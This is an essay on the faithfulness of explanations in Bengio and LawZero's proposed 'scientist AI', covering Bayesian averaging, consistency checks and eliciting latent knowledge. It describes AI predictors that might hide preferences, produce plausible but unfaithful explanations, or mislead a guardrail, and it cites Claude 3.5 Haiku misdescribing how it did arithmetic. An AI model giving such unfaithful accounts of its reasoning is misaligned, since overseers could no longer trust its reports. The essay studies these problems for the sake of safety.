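# Faithfulness of an AI's stated hypotheses to the computation behind its predictions

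## What a scientist AI states and how it predicts

A scientist AI is a proposed AI that would explain observations with theories and answer questions with probabilities, without having goals of its own. The idea comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. Nobody has reported a complete scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and researchers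 are still building the system.

A scientist AI would give its user a numerical prediction, such as a 75% chance that a patient recovers, along with one or more relevant theories in readable language. A neural network produces the prediction and may not have used the theories to do so, although most users would take them as the reasons for it.

### The two parts of the 2025 design

A scientist AI has a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes in observations and generates theories that would explain them. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, that links causes to effects. It may mention things nobody has observed directly. A theory that the system shows to its user is a stated hypothesis.

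The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it takes the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. A neural network, called the inference network, computes these probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues separate the two parts because they expect the theories to be much smaller than the machinery for using them. In the board game Go, one of their examples, the rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, and perfect play is computationally infeasible. Similarly, the equations of quantum mechanics are short, but it is very hard to derive the properties of a large molecule from them.

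So the readable part of the system is small, and the part that produces the answers is large and opaque. The 2025 paper accepts that, although users could question the system about its leading explanations, the quick and often more precise answer "will generally remain uninterpretable". Similarly, a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still relies on fast intuitions about it that are hard to put into words. Accepting uninterpretable answers is in tension with the same paper's core safety requirement that humans understand why the system gives the outputs it does.

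### How theories get their weights

Data rarely single out one theory, so the world model keeps many and gives each a weight. The weights follow Bayes' rule. A theory's prior is its probability before anyone looks at the data. Its likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory were true. Multiplying the two for every theory, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior: the probabilities of the rival theories after taking the data into account. In symbols, with T for a theory and D for the data:

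P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

The prior in the 2025 design favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. A long theory keeps substantial weight in the posterior only if it explains the data much better than shorter ones. When the paper appeared, researchers had approximated such posteriors only for short theories in narrow domains, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains to be shown how the methods scale.

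To answer a question, the system averages over the theories. Each theory gives some probability to the answer Y, and that probability counts in proportion to the theory's posterior. The paper puts the rule in words. As a formula it reads:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

The sum runs over all theories T, and statisticians call the result the posterior predictive. Bengio and colleagues want this average because it is more cautious. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and only one of them predicts that an action is harmful. A network that has settled on the other theory will confidently rate the action as safe, while the average will still give some probability to harm.

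### A worked example

Suppose two theories about a drug remain plausible after a clinical trial. Theory A is that the drug blocks the receptor, the molecule on the patient's cells through which the disease does its damage. Theory B is that the drug does nothing. If the two had equal priors, and the trial results were 1.5 times as probable under A as under B, their posteriors would be 0.6 and 0.4. The task is to predict whether a new patient who takes the drug will recover.

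| Theory | Posterior | Chance of recovery if the theory is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the drug blocks the receptor | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| B: the drug does nothing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Both together | 1.0 | | 0.60 |

Now suppose the inference network, given the same question, returns 0.75. The theories account for 0.60, which leaves a gap of 0.15.

The gap may be approximation error, meaning that the network has learned to imitate the sum but does so imperfectly. The formula gives exactly 0.75 if theory A has a weight of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.6, so a network that gave A too much weight would produce this answer. If the gap is approximation error, 0.60 is the better number and the user should disregard the network's.

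The gap may instead come from unstated knowledge, which is information that affects the prediction but appears in no stated hypothesis. Suppose the network has inferred which hospital treats the patient, and patients there do better whichever theory about the drug is true. If 95% of them recover when A is true and 45% when B is, the weighted average is 0.57 + 0.18 = 0.75. In this case the network's number is the better one, but a doctor who reads theories A and B and then sees 0.75 will credit the drug with the hospital's effect. The doctor cannot tell from the numbers alone which of these cases this is.

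The hospital affects the prediction through the last factor of the formula, P(Y | X, T). Writing the factor this way assumes that once we know the theory, the data provide no further information about the answer. *PriorGuide* (2025), a paper on adapting inference networks to new priors, gives a fuller form of the posterior predictive, in which this factor is P(Y | X, T, D) and so depends on the data as well. The two forms agree when each theory covers everything relevant. Theories A and B cover only the drug, so the records of past patients may still hold information about hospitals. Bengio and colleagues expect partial theories to be normal in a large system. An answer that differs from the short formula's result is therefore not always a mistake.

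### Why a neural network stands in for the sum

With two theories, the average takes one line of arithmetic. A real system would face more theories than any computer could list, and each would leave many facts open. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass as an example of the problem. It is fairly easy to estimate how probable wet grass is if it is raining, but estimating how probable rain is if the grass is wet requires weighing every alternative, including snow, sleet, a neighbour's sprinkler and all their combinations. Each yes-or-no fact that the question leaves out doubles the number of cases, so fifty such facts produce about a million billion cases.

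The best-known older method for approximating such sums is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possibilities at random and tallies those it visits. It can be slow, and it can stay near one group of good theories and miss another. The 2025 design uses amortized inference, which trains a network once to give quick approximate answers instead of doing a full calculation for every question. Most of the computing happens during training, as *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) explains, and each later answer takes little computation.

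In a simple version of the training, applied to the drug, each round would start by drawing a theory from the posterior, so that A comes up 60% of the time. The round would then simulate a patient in a world where that theory is true and record whether the patient recovers. The network would output a probability of recovery, and the training would adjust the network to give a little more probability to what happened. Over many rounds, 80% of the patients simulated under A recover and 30% of those simulated under B, so 60% recover overall. The network scores best by outputting 0.60, so it arrives at the average without anyone computing the sum.

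The AI also doesn't have to name a theory to make such a prediction. Prior-data fitted networks, which mostly handle tables of data, already predict this way. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) describes how developers sample many data-generating processes, which can be wholly synthetic, and train the network to predict new outcomes from each one's data. The network's output approximates the posterior predictive distribution. *Position* (2025), an essay that argues for such networks, notes that they model this distribution directly, and not the posterior over the hidden quantity that generated the data. A network can therefore give good averages without any component that corresponds to theory A or theory B. Predicting from tables of data is very different from doing general science, but the same training principle would apply to a scientist AI.

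A network of this sort is reliable only on cases like those in its training data. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states this limit for its own method, whose approximation is valid only for the kinds of cases that the training simulator covers. If no simulated patient resembled the real one, an error of 0.15 would not be very surprising.

The training data determines what the network can learn beyond the theories. Bengio and colleagues write that the network could in principle learn from simulated data alone, but that developers can add real data too. A network trained only on patients simulated from A and B, neither of which mentions hospitals, cannot learn that hospitals differ, so the gap of 0.15 could only be error. If the training also includes real patient records, the hospital becomes a plausible explanation for the gap. Even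 a larger system trained only on simulated data could have unstated knowledge, since its world model would hold many theories that the user never sees, and some of those might mention hospitals.

The posterior weights may also come from the inference network. To weigh a theory, the system has to compute how probable the data are if the theory is true. This requires another intractable sum, which Bengio and colleagues suggest the inference machine could estimate. The 0.6 and 0.4 in the example would then be network outputs too, so comparing 0.75 with 0.60 would test whether the network is consistent with itself, and only indirectly test it against the theories.

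### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a separate component learns to write explanations from ones that people wrote, its explanations will tend to be convincing, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

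Asking readers whether a theory seems right does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, and that people who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. They also argue that explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful, using the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the odd explanations would lead them to reject wrong answers, but the highlighted text would have nothing to do with how the system produced its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg are also wary of models that their designers call inherently interpretable, and hold them to the same tests as any other model. A scientist AI could be described this way because its theories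 are readable.

Even a matching prediction would not show that the network used the theories. Had the network returned 0.60, the theories would have fitted its answer perfectly, but a network that had only learned that 60% of past patients recovered would also return 0.60, without using either theory. Inferring shared reasoning from shared answers requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption.

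They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process behind an output, so it loses information, and a critic who looks hard enough will find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the process. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs. A scientist AI's theories might account for nearly all of its answers about drug trials but very few of its answers about elections.

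### The question and the four views

When a scientist AI gives a probability and states some theories, how far did the content of those theories determine the probability, and how much did anything unstated contribute? A theory could be idle, in which case the network would have returned 0.75 whatever the world model had printed. Or it could be at work but incomplete, with the receptor theory explaining part of the answer and the hospital the rest. Bengio does not promise full disclosure. The published summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, allows that such a system may withhold knowledge, though it would not lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned.)

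There are four main views on how an AI's stated hypotheses relate to its predictions. The first is that predictions pass through the stated hypotheses. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure", and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, the Predictor, that can average over statements proposed by an Explainer. The second, more sceptical view is that the network reaches its answer by other means and the stated hypotheses are accounts given after the fact. The third is that hypotheses should be written as programs, so that running the hypothesis produces the prediction. The fourth is that a hypothesis only has to support the prediction well, even if it is not among the prediction's causes.

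## The view that predictions pass through the stated hypotheses

LawZero holds that a scientist AI can reason in sentences people can read, and that these sentences help produce its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues put this forward in a non-technical overview in March 2026. Bengio and colleagues gave a formal version that summer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The overview uses "estimator" for the Predictor and "generator" for the Explainer.

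### From question to answer

The system works with statements that are either true or false, such as "the drug blocks the receptor". The Predictor, written Q, is the inference network. Given a context x, such as a patient's record, it returns Q(y | x), the probability it assigns to a statement y, such as "the patient recovers".

Most of the training data is text, and people write many things that are false, so LawZero's pipeline would attach a source to most sentences before training. If a newspaper prints "the drug blocks the receptor", the pipeline would record that the newspaper printed this sentence on that date, which is true whether or not the drug blocks the receptor. It would enter only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts. The claim that the drug blocks the receptor is then usually a latent statement, meaning that nobody has observed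 whether it is true, and the Predictor assigns it a probability.

The Predictor can give a direct answer, in one pass through the network. It can also answer through hypotheses, which takes four steps:

1. The Explainer, a second trained model, reads the question and proposes a few latent statements that bear on it. It may also arrange them, for example in a chain where each statement depends on the ones before.
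2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system draws truth values at random from those probabilities. The result of one draw is written z.
3. The Predictor gives the probability of y in light of both the context and the drawn truth values, Q(y | x, z).
4. The system repeats this with fresh draws, and possibly fresh statements, and averages the results.

With K draws, the answer is

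Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)]

In the earlier drug example, the Predictor gives "the drug blocks the receptor" a probability of 0.6, and gives recovery a probability of 0.8 if that statement is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the statement comes out true in six of ten draws, the average probability of recovery is 0.60. Seven would give 0.65, and more draws would bring the average closer to 0.60. The system can return the statements it used along with the average.

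The Explainer only selects a few statements that seem to matter and has no role in deciding whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation. Fornasiere and colleagues add that it need not be trustworthy. They compare it to the untrusted prover in the theory of proof systems, whose arguments are checked by a limited but reliable verifier. The Explainer may propose something misleading or self-serving, as long as a neutral Predictor then evaluates it.

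The view is most persuasive when the latent statements form a proof sketch, an example that Bengio and colleagues use. Suppose someone asks whether a conjecture follows from certain axioms, and the direct answer is an uninformative probability of 0.5. The Explainer proposes two lemmas. The Predictor gives the first a probability of 0.98, the second 0.97 if the first holds, and the conjecture 0.99 if both hold. If the conjecture's probability stays at 0.5 when either lemma fails, the weighted average over these cases is about 0.97. The network could not reach this answer in one pass but did reach it with the lemmas, so the lemmas contributed to the prediction.

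### Reasons to think the statements matter

In the proof, the gain in confidence is evidence that the statements matter. For ordinary questions, LawZero relies on how the system learns.

One reason concerns gradients, the signals that set how each training step adjusts the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that latent statements send gradients back into Q, so the reasoning the system expresses has to contribute to accurate prediction. They specify their training objective, J, mainly by its properties: it is zero when all of Q's answers match the posterior, and positive otherwise. A standard objective, the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, is enough to show the effect. Let p be the probability that the drug blocks the receptor, and let a and b be the chances of recovery if it does and if it doesn't. The network's overall probability of recovery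 is pa + (1 − p)b. When a patient recovers, the objective changes with p at the rate

(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, so each recovery raises p. Each patient who fails to recover lowers p, at a rate of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. If 60% of patients recover, these effects cancel and p stays at 0.6. If more recover, p rises. The Predictor can therefore learn about a receptor that nobody has examined from doctors' observations of whether patients recover.

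The design also requires the Explainer to include the truth of a person's claim among its latent statements whenever a question involves that claim. Bengio explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this forces the model to estimate whether the claim is true, as well as whether the person made it. Suppose the manufacturer issues a press release saying that the drug blocks the receptor, and would do so with probability 0.9 if this were true and 0.6 if it were false. The release then raises p from 0.6 to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or 0.69. The same fact can help explain a package leaflet and an independent laboratory's paper, whereas a model that contained only people's claims would have to explain each separately. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect facts to be central to the best explanations, though they label this an assumption.

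A statement is of little use to a reader if the network uses it to mean something else. The safeguard is semantic anchoring, the idea that a statement's meaning is fixed by all the places where the same wording has to fit the evidence. For example, the words "the drug blocks the receptor" name the latent statement and are also what the press release claims. The Predictor has to handle them consistently across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and laboratory measurements. If the network used them to mean "this patient is in a good hospital", it might predict recoveries well, but it would do badly on the laboratory results. A second, hidden meaning would also make the network's account of the data longer, which the design penalizes.

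The last reason is probabilistic consistency. Suppose an AI agent wants to run some code, and the Predictor's direct answer puts the probability of harm at 0.05. The Explainer proposes the statement "this code deletes the backups". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.5, and gives harm a probability of 0.4 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. These numbers imply a probability of harm of 0.21, so they can't all be right, and J penalizes the mismatch. To keep the 0.05 without this penalty, the network would have to underestimate the chance that the code deletes the backups or the chance that deleting them causes harm, and either error could conflict with its answers to other questions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an argument can't be plausible at every step and still reach a harmful conclusion without some penalty to the network.

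This makes lying harder, which is an advantage over a single unexplained number. It is less clear whether this makes the explanation faithful.

### Consistent explanations that do nothing

Bengio and colleagues also make the stronger claim that if a plausible-looking rationale doesn't support its conclusion, it must break the consistency constraints, and J will penalize it. This is true if the rationale points to a different conclusion, as with the backups, but not if it has no bearing on the conclusion.

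The constraint in question is the law of total probability:

Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

The law holds for every statement z, including irrelevant ones. Suppose the direct answer is that the patient has a 0.75 chance of recovery, and the Explainer generates the statement "a coin tossed in Oslo this morning landed heads". The Predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5, and gives recovery a probability of 0.75 whichever way the coin landed. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75, so the explanation is consistent with the direct answer even though the coin had nothing to do with it.

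A statement about a coin is obviously irrelevant to a patient's recovery. "The patient's body absorbs the drug within an hour" sounds relevant, but it may be just as irrelevant if the speed of absorption makes no difference to recovery. The Predictor's check on the Explainer wouldn't catch this, because it tests whether a statement is true, and this one probably is. Gradients don't help either. The numerator of the rate of change above is a − b, so when the two chances of recovery are equal, the patient's outcome doesn't change the statement's probability. Nor does the rule about including people's claims help, since it puts a statement on the list without making the answer depend on it.

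A simple way to find idle statements is to ask the Predictor for the answer twice, once with the statement true and once with it false. The last column of the table below shows the difference between the two answers. The receptor's row uses 0.95 and 0.45, the numbers for a network that has detected that the patient's hospital is good.

| Statement z | Probability of z | Recovery if z is true | Recovery if z is false | Average | Difference |
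|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| The body absorbs the drug within an hour | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| The drug blocks the receptor | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The patient gets well again | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Every row averages to 0.75, so all four statements would pass a consistency check. The difference immediately singles out the coin and the absorption rate. Without these numbers, a reader could tell the receptor from the coin only by how relevant each statement sounds, which is a judgement of plausibility.

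However, the comparison can give a large difference for a statement that explains nothing. "The patient gets well again" has the largest possible difference, but it only restates the prediction. The Predictor makes its whole forecast when it gives this statement a probability of 0.75, and the last step copies that number. LawZero's preference for causes that explain many observations counts against such restatements, since a sentence about one patient's recovery explains little else. Still, the definition of the Explainer asks only for statements relevant to explaining the question, which does not exclude a restatement of the answer.

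Overlapping statements can hide each other's effect on a prediction. If the Explainer's hypotheses include both "the drug blocks the receptor" and "the drug stops the receptor from working", changing one while the other stays true may barely change the prediction, so neither will seem to affect it. Changing both together would show their effect.

The difference of 0.50 in the receptor's row correctly shows that the receptor matters, but it doesn't show that the hospital matters too. A network that had learned nothing about hospitals would produce the same difference, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.50.

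### Where unstated knowledge can go

The hospital's effect must enter the calculation through the probability of the statement, the prediction that follows from it, or both.

Suppose training could adjust only p. If 75% of the patients recover, the upward and downward pushes on p balance at 0.9, where the average prediction is 0.75. The network would then report 90% confidence in a theory about receptors when the evidence for it supports only 60%, and the extra confidence would reflect information about a hospital. Semantic anchoring should prevent this by using laboratory measurements and other evidence about the receptor to hold p near 0.6, however many patients recover.

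But the network still has to predict the recoveries. With p fixed, training can raise the two conditional predictions from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.95 and 0.45. The receptor statement keeps its ordinary meaning and its correct probability, but Q(y | x, z) now includes the hospital's effect, which no statement mentions. The explanation can therefore be incomplete even when anchoring works as LawZero intends.

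More training wouldn't fix this, because the correct value of P(y | x, z) already averages over everything that z leaves out. If u stands for the unstated facts, then

P(y | x, z) = Σ_u P(u | x, z) P(y | x, z, u)

A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would use its information about hospitals here, and it would get the best possible score on J whether or not the Explainer ever mentioned hospitals. J also depends only on the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as a function from questions to probabilities, so two networks that give the same answers to every question have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

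### Is there an information bottleneck?

Fornasiere and colleagues say that having the generator propose causal hypotheses in a readable form creates an "information bottleneck", so that predictions have to pass through an interpretable structure. Taken strictly, that means the context can affect the answer only by way of the statements. The formula would be

Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(z | x) Q(y | z)

The last factor in the summer paper is Q(y | x, z), which still includes the context. At the final step, the Predictor therefore receives the patient's entire record, including the name of the hospital, along with the statements. That step is another pass through the same opaque network, in effect a direct answer to a longer question. The prediction may depend heavily on the statements or, as with the coin, not at all.

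If x were removed from the last factor and the Explainer had mentioned only the receptor, the final step would have no access to the hospital's name. The answer would fall back to 0.60, unless the network distorted the receptor's probability in the way that anchoring is meant to prevent. To get back to 0.75 without that distortion, the Explainer would have to add something like "patients at this hospital recover more often than usual", which the doctor would then see. Removing x would also make predictions less accurate on questions where the useful information is hard to put into words. For example, five sentences might not capture a radiologist's impression of a scan.

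Direct answers are a more basic problem for the claim, because they have no statements for the prediction to pass through. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor return its estimate without latent statements, and they write the output as Q(y | x) whether or not it uses them. An operator could require answers through hypotheses for important questions, such as whether an agent's action will cause harm, but the final step would still be opaque.

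So the claim of a bottleneck doesn't hold for the design in the summer paper. The weaker claim that does hold is that when an answer goes through hypotheses, the stated hypotheses are inputs to the calculation, and anyone with access to the Predictor can measure how much the answer depends on them.

The stated hypotheses will explain much more for some questions than for others. In the proof, the step from the two lemmas to the conjecture is short, and a mathematician could check it without the network, so nearly everything that matters is written down. In the medical case, getting from "the drug blocks the receptor" to a probability for this patient takes most of what the network has learned about medicine, and the stated hypothesis covers only a small part of that. The view seems most credible where the last step is small enough for a person to check.

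Fornasiere and colleagues make a more cautious claim about hidden goals. If the estimator did end up with preferences it never stated, they expect that having to give explicit causal reasoning would make those preferences harder to hide and easier to discover. This expectation doesn't require the stated hypotheses to be a strict bottleneck for the predictions.

### What LawZero concedes

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved" and that their design only partly mitigates it. The network may have internal representations that no sentence from the Explainer can express, and these could contain beliefs that are missing from the stated hypotheses. They also allow that the Predictor may have implicit knowledge of deductions that stays in its hidden layers, the stages between question and answer. Such hidden knowledge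 is compatible with their standard of epistemic caution, which only rules out confidence that the posterior doesn't support.

In the talk, Bengio promises honesty only for confident answers, and only in the limit of enough data and computing power. When the system reports that it is uncertain, it may still have worked out the answer. This could be good enough for a guardrail, since the operator can block any action that the system doesn't confidently rate as safe. It is much less satisfactory for a scientist who wants to learn what the system has worked out.

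Bengio was asked which part of the programme might be hardest, and he named the risk that the meanings of latent statements drift. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested testing whether the statements have the meanings an ordinary language model would assign to them.

LawZero can make these concessions because its safety case doesn't depend on complete explanations. Bengio and colleagues see the remaining danger as a process hidden in the network's weights that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that to do serious harm, this process would have to either show up in the explanations or give coordinated wrong answers to many questions. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the possible Predictors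 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

That argument concerns wrong answers. The Predictor that returns 0.75 because of the hospital is giving the right answer with an incomplete explanation, so the safety theorem does not cover this case. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues argue that isolated drift in the meanings of statements is tolerable and that only drift coordinated towards harm is dangerous. That may well be right for safety, but a single statement whose meaning has drifted is enough to mislead a reader.

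### Experiments so far

The case for this view is still an argument about a design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the summer paper, described the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and said that it proposes experiments to test them. No published result on the Explainer has turned up so far. In late November 2026, LawZero's list of papers, *Research*, contained one experimental study. In that study, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by masking parts of it or adding random noise. The models could often tell which sentence the disturbance had affected. This is evidence about what networks can report of their own states, but it doesn't test whether latent statements affect predictions. The list may omit other experiments.

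The work seems to be moving towards larger tests. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which it plans to use to train and evaluate core components of the scientist AI at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that the organization had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to existing models.

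Researchers also don't need to wait for the finished system. Bengio and colleagues don't want to build the real Predictor from an existing language model, but they say that fine-tuning one on their objective and data could provide evidence about the approach. They suggest inspecting the Explainer's statements and checking whether the Predictor treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X", whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether it respects contradictions and entailments. These tests mostly concern what the statements mean. To find out whether the statements affect the predictions, researchers could also record Q(y | x, z) with each statement true and then false, which takes two calls to the network per statement.

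## The view that stated hypotheses are accounts given after the fact

On the sceptical view, the theories shown with a scientist AI's answers are produced separately from the network's computation of those answers. In the drug example, the network would return 0.75 whether or not the receptor theory was printed.

Bengio and colleagues accept that quick answers will mostly stay uninterpretable, but want users to be able to ask for increasingly detailed explanations. However, each explanation is another output of the same system, so if the first was an account given after the fact, later ones may be too.

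### Why accuracy doesn't reward disclosure

A large network can store far more than a short theory. A page of 2,500 characters takes about 20,000 bits, while a network with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but a small fraction could still hold more regularities than any scientist would read through.

Training for accuracy pushes the network to use information that its stated theories leave out. Suppose half the patients in the drug example go to good hospitals, where the chance of recovery is 0.75, and half go to weaker ones, where it is 0.45. The two stated theories don't include hospitals and give 0.60 for everyone. A common rule scores a forecast at log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A network that predicts 0.60 for every patient averages 0.971 bits per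 patient. A network that predicts 0.75 at the good hospitals and 0.45 at the weaker ones averages 0.811 bits at the former and 0.993 at the latter, or 0.902 overall. Its score is 0.069 bits per patient lower, whether or not any stated theory includes hospitals.

The 2025 design also constrains the theories somewhat. Its prior favours short theories, so a longer theory wins only if it saves more bits in explaining the data than it adds in length. At 8 bits a character, the sentence "Patients recover more often at some hospitals than at others" takes about 490 bits, which it would save after roughly 7,000 patients. A usable theory would also have to name the good hospitals, which takes more bits. The design therefore favours stating regularities that matter in many thousands of cases. But an equally strong effect that shows up in only 50 patients saves about 3 bits, fewer than a single word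 takes, so the best short theory leaves it out.

No such explicit penalty applies to the network's size. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to keep improving as developers make it larger. It might learn thousands of small effects that are not worth stating individually but together change a prediction substantially. A theory could in principle include these effects by specifying the parameters of a specialized machine-learning predictor, but then nobody could read it. Bengio and colleagues would accept such theories only as a last resort, because they aren't compact.

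How much this matters probably depends on the field. A few laws explain most of a falling stone's motion, but a patient's recovery depends on many small influences, and an AI's stated hypotheses could leave out many of them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking the network what else it has learned may not help. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses these predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is happening. To predict such footage correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering internally, even though the footage doesn't show it.

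One remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The trainers can only use cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. The direct translator turns the model's internal state into a true answer. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, and the trainers have no examples of this because they would have been fooled too.

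Rewarding answers that depend closely on the model's internal state would not necessarily favour the translator. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the scenarios that a human viewer would find possible. Its answers then change whenever the state changes, but they convey nothing about what the state represents. In the same way, a scientist AI's theories could be effects of the network's internal state without describing it.

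The human simulator is a danger for any scientist AI whose training rewards theories that readers find convincing. LawZero avoids such a reward. Even so, the network could answer every question about the receptor truthfully, and nobody would learn about the hospital unless they asked about it.

### Explanations that an outsider could have given

Nobody has a finished scientist AI to test, so the evidence on whether explanations match decisions comes from people and language models. In most of these experiments, the explanation comes after the decision or in a separate conversation. This setup is closer to showing a theory beside a direct answer than to LawZero's answers through hypotheses, where the statements are inputs to the final step.

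Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), described experiments in which people misjudged what had influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

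In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "ocean–moon", were meant to make a particular answer more likely later, such as "Tide" when the students had to name a detergent. These pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of the students could remember them.

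The students' reasons weren't necessarily false. About half of the expected answers would have come up without the word pairs, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. A student who names Tide partly because her mother uses it and partly because of a word pair she doesn't mention is much like a network whose stated hypothesis includes the receptor theory but omits the hospital.

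Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with the people around them. The best evidence for this is that outsiders gave similar answers. When other people read a description of the word experiment and estimated the effect of each word pair, their estimates correlated positively with the students' reports. Both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said that it increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same.

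These experiments probably overstate how often people make such errors, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected them. Still, their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants'. They also acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people might give more accurate accounts if someone interrupted them during a decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

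Choice blindness experiments deal with some of these problems by looking at individual decisions. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of 354 trials. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes trials where participants said afterwards that they had noticed something.

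The others explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. A few described the face they had originally picked, so some trace of the real decision survived. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found the effect with samples of jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Explanations can therefore sound normal when they have no connection to the decision, although this doesn't show that ordinary explanations lack that connection.

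Language models can also explain themselves with borrowed theories. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by examining its features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent recognizable concepts. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel group used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

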